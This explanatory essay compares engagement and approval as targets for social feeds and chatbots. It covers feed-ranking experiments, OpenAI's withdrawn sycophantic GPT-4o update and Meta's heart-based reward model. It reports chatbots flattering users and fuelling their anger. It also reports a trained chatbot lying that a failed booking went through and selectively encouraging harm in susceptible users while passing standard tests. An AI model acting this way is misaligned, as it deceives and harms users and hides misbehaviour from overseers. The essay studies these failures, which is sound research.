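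Once the reflective self has had enough, the visit continues only for as long as posts keep hooking the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, which bring no value and still cost W each. So

expected posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away. Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, and that the platform makes its posts steadily more moreish without making them any better:

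| Moreishness p | Posts seen per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement doubles as the value to the user falls to zero, and then the user leaves without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how much the content makes a user want more) changes, engagement is highest at the point where the user is just barely willing to come.

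Now suppose the platform starts from the first row and makes its posts interesting for longer, raising q to 0.8 and leaving p at zero. The user sees five posts and gets a value of 5. In an A/B test, this change would look the same as raising p to 0.5, because both lengthen visits from four posts to five. But raising q makes the user better off by 1, while raising p makes the user worse off by 1.

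Besides making content moreish, a platform can keep users longer by stretching content out, as with a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If q rises to 0.8 but v falls to 1.5, the user again sees five posts and gets a value of only 2.5. Reply B is a conversational example, since it kept the tenant talking by holding back a trick that landlords hate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value to users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Some platforms may meet these conditions, and those platforms should maximize engagement. To find out which ones do, the researchers suggest asking users how satisfied they are after short and long visits. If satisfaction at first rises with the length of the visit and later falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

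The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it can see only their behavior. Putting profit ahead of users would be an additional problem. The model is theoretical, with no estimates of p or q for any real feed. It also treats what users want on reflection as their true preferences, which is a philosophical choice. The Twitter audit fits the model in that people spent more time on a feed whose political tweets they wanted less. But it also complicates the picture of a wise reflective self held back by impulses, because ranking by survey answers, presumably the more reflective signal, removed the other side's opinions.

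### What happens when the ranking is switched off

The largest tests found little evidence that removing engagement ranking makes people less angry or hostile. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram to largely chronological feeds for three months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Polarization and political attitudes didn't detectably change. Broad measures like these typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations when a platform changes its ranking.

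With chronological feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological timeline since 2016. They saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, but the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher.

These results count against the idea that a chronological feed is the healthy default. They are less informative about engagement as a target, because nobody in the 2020 experiments got a feed ranked on engagement alone. The normal feeds also included measures of quality, such as penalties for suspicious sources, and switching to time order removed many of those penalties along with the engagement predictions.

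A chronological feed also can't undo the algorithm's earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, using an experiment they ran in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

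Switching on Twitter's engagement ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the ranking off did not significantly change any of these opinions.

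The likely explanation is whom people followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people moved to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept following the accounts they had already added. So the null result from 2020 might come from testing only what happens when the algorithm is turned off. This doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking had earlier changed anyone's mind, since X promoted conservative posts and Facebook may have behaved differently.

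Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties in either direction, although Milli and colleagues had found one immediately after people read particular tweets. Reactions to single tweets may fade. Both experiments also leave out any effect the ranking has by changing what people post. If Polish parties did become more negative to suit Facebook's ranking, their attacks would have reached users with chronological feeds too.

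### What it costs to remove the hostility

A more targeted experiment left the engagement ranking in place and moved only the hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran it on X during the 2024 US election campaign and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted the feeds of 1,256 people, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing hostile posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'.

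Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the true effect of the reduction could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported about five points less anger (out of 100) when they saw fewer hostile posts and five points more when they saw extra ones. These effects had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

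The effect on polarization seems to conflict with Gauthier and colleagues' findings, but the treatments were very different. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%. A chronological feed doesn't filter out hostile posts, so people who follow angry accounts will keep seeing angry posts.

Neither treatment significantly changed how often people opened X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reshared posts. Milli and colleagues take this as a sign that platforms could reduce hostility without harming their business. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74%, and both rates rose when people were shown more hostile posts. These differences could all be due to chance in a study of this size, but a product team would take a one-sixth fall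 in likes seriously if it appeared in a test on millions of users.

There is better evidence that ranking for quality can increase engagement over a longer period. Cunningham and colleagues collected it at a workshop attended by people from seven large platforms. YouTube once demoted tabloid-like videos and others it considered trashy. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group that had kept the old ranking. Facebook ran a similar test in reverse, removing some of its quality measures for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years.

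Companies usually run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. A team following that practice would have rejected YouTube's change and approved Facebook's removal of quality measures. Both decisions would have been wrong by the companies' own standards. Part of the apparent conflict between attention and value may therefore be a conflict between short-term and long-term attention.

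The two-selves model roughly predicts this. The impulsive self lengthens a visit, but the reflective self decides whether to make another one, so return visits are better evidence of value than time spent. Notifications weaken this argument because they can prompt the impulsive self to open the app too. But retention is still an engagement target, and a feed can bring people back for years without making them better off. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" changes and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them.

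Platforms can also predict approval directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time, and trained models to predict how everyone else would have answered. These models are weak, and one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. They can still be useful: when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one such model was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for that. Most of them have worked in the industry, and private claims that doing good also helps business should be treated with some caution.

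### Replies, and the code X runs now

How good an engagement target is depends on which actions it counts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked these users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and had a language model detect the same values in posts. For each person, they compared the two rankings of values using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

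The values expressed in posts from accounts that people chose to follow correlated moderately with their own values (0.30). The values that the algorithm boosted when choosing among those posts correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15), and the mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Recommended posts from strangers can't explain the mismatch, because the comparison used only posts from followed accounts.

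People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. The correlation for likes was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and it was higher for reposts. For replies it was close to zero, and slightly negative among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet Twitter's published formula from 2023 gave the predicted probability of a reply up to 27 times the weight of the predicted probability of a like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on participants' own actions cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If the loop exists, it would explain how a feed could drift away from its users' values without anyone intending it, much as Facebook's did when people clicked the angry face in protest.

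X has since replaced the ranking system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released new code on 20 January 2026, ten days after Musk promised to publish it and to do so again every four weeks. According to the description accompanying xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), updated on 15 May, one model now ranks posts from both followed accounts and strangers. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's language model Grok. The old system had hundreds of hand-designed features. The developers say they have removed every such feature, helloai reports in *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

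X's ranking objective has changed much less than the system that implements it. A walkthrough of the May code by dicemanorama (2026) describes a model that predicts 19 types of engagement and combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as Facebook's ranking did, with negative weights for actions X doesn't want. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, codepointer's analysis of the 2026 code, lists 18 probabilities and one other metric, with negative weights on the last four terms. A post therefore loses points if it is likely to make the user block its author. Later steps lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and of posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow.

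Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code makes the algorithm clearer, since Grok's role in the ranking remained uncertain. The May release partly addresses this, because it includes a pre-trained model and a program that runs the whole process from finding posts to ranking them. But the network learned its own features, so an auditor can't tell how it treats angry posts by reading the code. Someone would have to run posts through it and compare how it ranks them, or repeat the 2023 survey. The studies of Twitter and X users described here all collected their data before the new system, so none of them measures its effect on feeds.

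Twitter's ranking formula treats annoyance differently depending on how the user reacts. Blocking the account behind an infuriating post trains the model to show fewer posts like it, while replying to argue trains it to show more, if replies still earn points as they did in 2023.

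## ChatGPT and the training signal from thumbs-up and side-by-side votes

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers and asks which is better. A thumbs-up or a vote for one answer expresses approval, whereas a reply to a tweet can be praise or abuse. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave this feedback a larger role in training, and the resulting model was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

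### OpenAI's account of the April update

The April update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's fullest explanation of it is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

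OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It gave no weights. But a new signal can have this effect even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. If all agreeing replies earn the same reward, and so do all corrections, ideal training with a KL penalty of β gives

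odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × exp(gap / β)

where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Say the chatbot agrees 20% of the time before training, and β = 1. A primary reward that favors corrections by one point cuts this to 8%. Now add a thumbs reward that favors agreement by 1.5 points. The gap becomes +0.5, and the chatbot agrees 29% of the time. The primary reward still favors corrections by a full point, but training now makes the chatbot more sycophantic than it was at the start.

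OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly off", but according to OpenAI, they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. The company decided to release the update based on the favorable test results, despite the testers' unease.

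The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behavior on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that it routinely used thumbs clicks to train its models, so the April update probably expanded their role rather than introducing them.

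### What the newspapers added

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The article reported that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version called HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't mention return visits in connection with this update.

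The newspaper's sources also remembered more specific warnings. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and three employees said it set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. That doesn't fit well with OpenAI's claim that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion never became part of the formal test results, but it's hard to believe that nobody noticed the problem.

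OpenAI withdrew HH and restored GG, a version from late March that it called more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH alone can't explain the harmful conversations they describe, because it was live for only about four days and the conversations took place throughout the spring and summer. A newspaper's collection of cases also can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

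Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between two side-by-side answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. People involved in the training said that staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on these signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates because people liked the results, even though some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

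OpenAI's post-mortem mentions side-by-side preferences only as a measure in A/B tests. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, users' votes were also shaping GPT-4o well before the reward based on thumbs ratings in April 2025. That would help explain why Altman found more than one update too sycophantic.

### Who votes, and on what

A side-by-side vote compares two answers to the same prompt, so it fits the Bradley-Terry loss without adjustment, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels only one answer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs. Such a model would work like an engagement classifier, but would predict whether the user gave a thumbs-up instead of whether they stayed or replied.

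Most ChatGPT users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose 1,000 people get an honest answer about their business plan, and 30 click thumbs-up while 20 click thumbs-down. Another 1,000 get a flattering answer, and 50 click thumbs-up while 15 click thumbs-down. The share of positive clicks is 60% for the honest answer and 77% for the flattering one, so a model trained on these clicks will favor flattery. The training data leaves out the 950 people in the first group and 935 in the second who clicked neither. Side-by-side votes can reach some of the people who don't click, but people still vote right after reading, when they may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

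Users who click thumbs-up or vote between two answers are judging responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results from having the same person write the prompt and label the answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest a reason in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Raters may favor answers that match their own beliefs, and whoever typed a mistaken claim is the most likely to believe it. A paid annotator has less reason to defend the mistake. If so, user feedback should produce more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but this is their conjecture, and they haven't tested it.

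### How a release test selects for return visits

Meta's A/B tests on its AI characters favored versions that raised usage, and OpenAI's tests could do the same. Suppose OpenAI rewarded only accuracy and safety in training, then tested several candidates on some of its users and released the one with the highest return rate. If people come back for flattery, the released model will tend to be more flattering than the average candidate.

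Candidates differ from one another for many small reasons, such as the mix of training data or the order of the examples. If their return rates follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that flattery and return rates have a correlation of 0.5 across candidates. Then

expected extra flattery in the winner = 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 standard deviations

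If each winner becomes the starting point for the next five candidates, flattery rises by about 2.9 standard deviations over five releases. Animal breeders see the same effect when they select for one trait and get others that tend to come with it. The calculation assumes perfectly precise tests and equal variation in every round, so a real company would see a smaller effect. The tests also favor useful answers if people return for those, which is why companies run them.

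Still, choosing one of five candidates supplies at most 2.3 bits of information, so A/B tests alone would need many releases to build up a strong habit of flattery. It seems that training on users' clicks pushed HH toward flattery and that the release test then favored it because it was popular. The earlier tests for intelligence and safety couldn't screen it out because they didn't measure sycophancy.

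Some observers suspected OpenAI of making ChatGPT flattering on purpose. Lambert disagreed, saying that the people leading behavior training at several AI companies didn't have retention "remotely on their radar". That may well be true and is compatible with the *Times* report, because a product team can choose releases based on retention even if the researchers choosing the rewards don't think about it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure, and Turley was in charge of the GPT-4o update.

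### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could see the effects of further training on users' clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tried something similar with simulated users. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers converted especially good or bad ratings into thumbs up or down. They then trained the chatbot on these labels, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from individual answers labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

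In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In a second setting, people wanted encouragement to use drugs, steal or become violent, and the chatbot learned to give it. It also learned to agree with even the most extreme views of people who asked political questions. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

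In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it behaved properly with everyone else. This maximizes the reward, because encouraging everyone would lose thumbs-ups from the other 98%, and encouraging nobody would lose the extra ones from the 2%.

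A company could easily miss this in its overall numbers. If harmful encouragement raises the thumbs-up rate among those 2% from 20% to 80%, the rate among all users rises by 1.2 percentage points, which would look like a modest success in an A/B test. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before.

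The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when that data made up 75% of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot discouraged people from making bookings instead, which was harder for the filtering model to detect.

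The researchers chose the 2% figure; it is not an estimate of how many real people would reward such behavior. They also wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about simulated users. It had GPT-4o imitate 497 real people and rank four chatbots as each person would. Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings almost perfectly matched the real ones. But the simulated users picked the real person's favorite only 32% of the time when they held their own conversations, and 40% when they read the real person's conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Simulations are therefore least reliable about differences between individuals, which targeting depends on.

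Even so, the incentive to treat susceptible users differently doesn't depend on the simulation's details, and it makes user feedback riskier than feedback from paid annotators. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and ChatGPT's memory can carry some of that into later conversations.

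### Approval ratings with no engagement data

The main experiment in *PRISM-X* tests whether training on approval is enough to make a chatbot flattering, because its models learned only from ratings, not from clicks, reading times or return visits. HH's success in its A/B test can't settle this, because that test measured return visits as well as approval. The ratings in *PRISM-X* came from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who wrote prompts and rated the replies in 2023 on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned from everyone's ratings together, while the other also adapted to each person.

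Two years later, 530 of the same people compared both versions with the original model and with a model given a description of the person in its prompt. They didn't know which was which. They chose the individually adapted model's first reply as their favorite 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. Adapting the model to each person therefore improved only a little on training it on everybody's ratings.

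The ratings had also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship, for instance by claiming to share the user's experiences. A language model scored these traits from 1 to 10, along with how specific the replies were. The researchers then estimated how many points each trait was worth on people's 100-point ratings, holding the other traits and the length of the conversation constant. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough idea of what each change was worth:

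| Trait | Change after training | Rating points per trait point | Approximate gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete replies | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These are correlations, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that people mostly rewarded concrete answers, but also rewarded flattery and false intimacy to a lesser degree. Training a model on the overall rating reinforces all three.

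Approval alone can therefore produce the traits that critics associate with engagement. The changes were small, about half a point on a ten-point scale, but they came on top of the preference training Meta had already given the original model. Length complicates the comparison between models, because the trained models' first replies were 71 characters longer and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared, while the individually adapted model kept a significant lead. The people who supplied the ratings had also written the prompts, so the experiment didn't test whether independent raters would have rewarded flattery less.

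People often behaved as if they preferred a different model from the one they named as their favorite. Kirk and colleagues found that people's ratings and what they said they would pay agreed on the best model 72% of the time. Stated judgments agreed with behavior, such as which model people wrote to first or how much they typed, only about 30 to 39% of the time. So even within an hour, choosing a model by engagement would often have given a different result. People were also more comfortable with personalization based on explicit ratings and stated preferences than with personalization inferred from their chat history or personality.

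Approval doesn't always favor flattery, though. Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual tests and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. When the researchers generated more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as they had predicted.

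Their theory starts from what raters do when one reply agrees with a mistake and the other corrects it. It converts each probability that people prefer the agreeing reply into log-odds, and averages these over all such pairs. If the average is positive, the Bradley-Terry model learns to favor agreement. A majority for flattery isn't enough. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time, and in the tenth they pick the correction 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but the average is

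0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

The model gives corrections a slightly higher average score because people preferred one of them so strongly. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices exactly, which it rarely does.

Stronger training can undo this advantage. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 5. Agreeing replies then average only 0.25. If a chatbot starts out agreeing 20% of the time, light training with β = 5 lowers the rate to 18%, but stronger training with β = 1 raises it to 43% because the chatbot produces the charming replies far more often. A company that checked its model only after light training could conclude that its reward discouraged flattery.

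Shapira and colleagues derive a training penalty for replies that agree with a false belief. In theory, a penalty of the right size keeps training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the chatbot's behavior as little as possible. The penalty requires software that can reliably detect agreement, including agreement by implication or selective framing. Training will tend to exploit any mistakes the software makes. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the penalty, so they don't know how useful it would remain.

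### What flattery does to trust and apologies

Sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people don't discount flattering answers, so those answers could do harm. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to an earlier draft of the paper, half got a version instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The other half got one instructed to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

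After the flattering conversation, people rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. Their willingness to apologize, make amends or change their behavior was half a point lower. The differences were larger in two experiments where participants imagined themselves in conflicts adapted from posts on the online forum Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. These participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had read the critical answer, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. These messages are closer to real behavior than ratings are, though writing one in an experiment is still different from apologizing to a friend.

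Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rating it 6% to 8% higher for competence and reliability and 6% to 9% higher for moral qualities such as integrity. They were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions, and many called it objective or fair. A friendly tone did not change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. OpenAI's testers had worried about HH's tone and style, but a neutral answer that takes the user's side seems to be just as harmful.

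Participants in one experiment read identical advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, yet it influenced them just as much. A label reminding people that they are talking to a machine probably won't protect them from its influence.

The experiments' main weakness is that they compared flattery with an AI that disapproved of whatever the user had done. Some of the 13% difference may reflect people's dislike of being scolded, and without a neutral version the experiments couldn't separate that from a liking for flattery. The researchers found, though, that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also asked people only whether they would return, and didn't check whether they did. But the *Times* report on HH describes a live product whose users liked the flattering version better and came back to it more.

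### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and might let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address release decisions more directly than the reward used in training. OpenAI had said in its first statement that it was revising how it used feedback, but it didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

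In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

By the definitions used here, the first aim is close to an approval target and the second is an engagement target. Return visits are better evidence of value than minutes spent, as the two-selves model implies. But Cheng's participants said they were more willing to return to the AI that flattered them, even though it made them less willing to repair a conflict. If they would in fact return more often, OpenAI can't tell from return visits whether ChatGPT has been useful or merely agreeable.

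That same month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had meanwhile said that ChatGPT could become friendlier again, and users could choose among several personalities. The usage goal gives whoever runs the next A/B test a strong reason to favor a version that people return to, although it isn't a reward signal and OpenAI could reach it by making ChatGPT more useful.

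In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that this would delay other work, including advertising. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman's memo also referred to the kind of user signals that had made GPT-4o popular. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had blamed an embarrassing release on relying too much on short-term user feedback.

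Subscribers pay OpenAI a fixed price, so longer conversations add computing costs (a point Lambert made in 2025) but no revenue. With advertising, longer conversations would offer more chances to show ads, and OpenAI would lose a financial reason to let people "get back to your life", as it put it in August 2025. This pressure could work entirely through decisions about which version to release, without anyone adding time spent to the reward.

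Neither OpenAI's promises from 2025 nor the controlled studies, which tested older models, establish what ChatGPT's training rewards in late 2026. An outsider would need to see the current reward weights and the measures OpenAI uses to decide each release. The sycophancy scores of rejected candidates would be especially useful, because if those models are consistently less flattering than the ones OpenAI releases, its selection process still favors flattery.

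## Meta's reward model for heart reactions

Unlike OpenAI, which never published the weight it gave to users' thumbs-up clicks, Meta published its weights for a similar experiment with Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot. Meta AI users can hold a finger on a reply to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, added its score to the chatbot's training at different weights, and tested the results on live users.

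### Why Meta chose hearts

The team wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last criterion, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared this with the share of messages that drew each reaction on the first day, controlling for how many prompts users sent and how often they generated images.

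| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of staying, per 10-point rise in its share |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

A heart expresses approval, but Meta picked it partly because it predicted return visits, which are a measure of engagement.

The link between hearts and staying is weaker than it looks in the table. If half of new users would stay anyway, raising their odds by 8% means about 52% would stay. That 8% is also for a ten-point difference in the heart rate, which is very large when only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. The best version in Meta's later test raised the rate by 0.028 points, which on these figures would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02%. And people who already like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and come back more often, so the correlation doesn't show that earning an extra heart makes anyone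 stay. Han and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

### Learning from one message in a thousand

Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be 99.9% accurate but useless. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, or 100,000 in one million examples. Collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million messages. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's reply and a label of 1 or 0. The model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was trained with the same cross-entropy loss as other engagement classifiers.

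Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so the scores are too high if read as real probabilities. A reply that scores 10% has a true chance of roughly 0.1% of getting a heart. This inflation doesn't change the order in which the model ranks replies.

The researchers tested the model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Given one random reply with a heart and one without, it would score the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. That may overstate how well it ranks two replies to the same prompt. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the model can do well just by identifying the topic.

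Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to rank replies without seeing two answers to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of paired replies, randomly deleted one from each pair and trained a model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. But the random deletion gave every topic the same chance of a positive label, whereas hearts are more common on some topics than others. When Meta later built reaction models for its AI characters, Nie and colleagues found that some could predict reactions by recognizing the type of conversation instead of judging the reply.

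A missing heart is also a poor sign of disapproval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a reaction as the product of two things. For hearts, this means

chance of a heart = chance that the user likes the reply × chance that a user who likes it reacts

If, for example, 90% of people like an answer about tax but only 0.05% of those people leave a heart, the chance of a heart is 0.045%. If 60% like a reply that consoles someone after a breakup and 0.5% of them leave a heart, the chance is 0.3%. An accurate heart predictor would score the consoling reply almost seven times higher, even though fewer people liked it.

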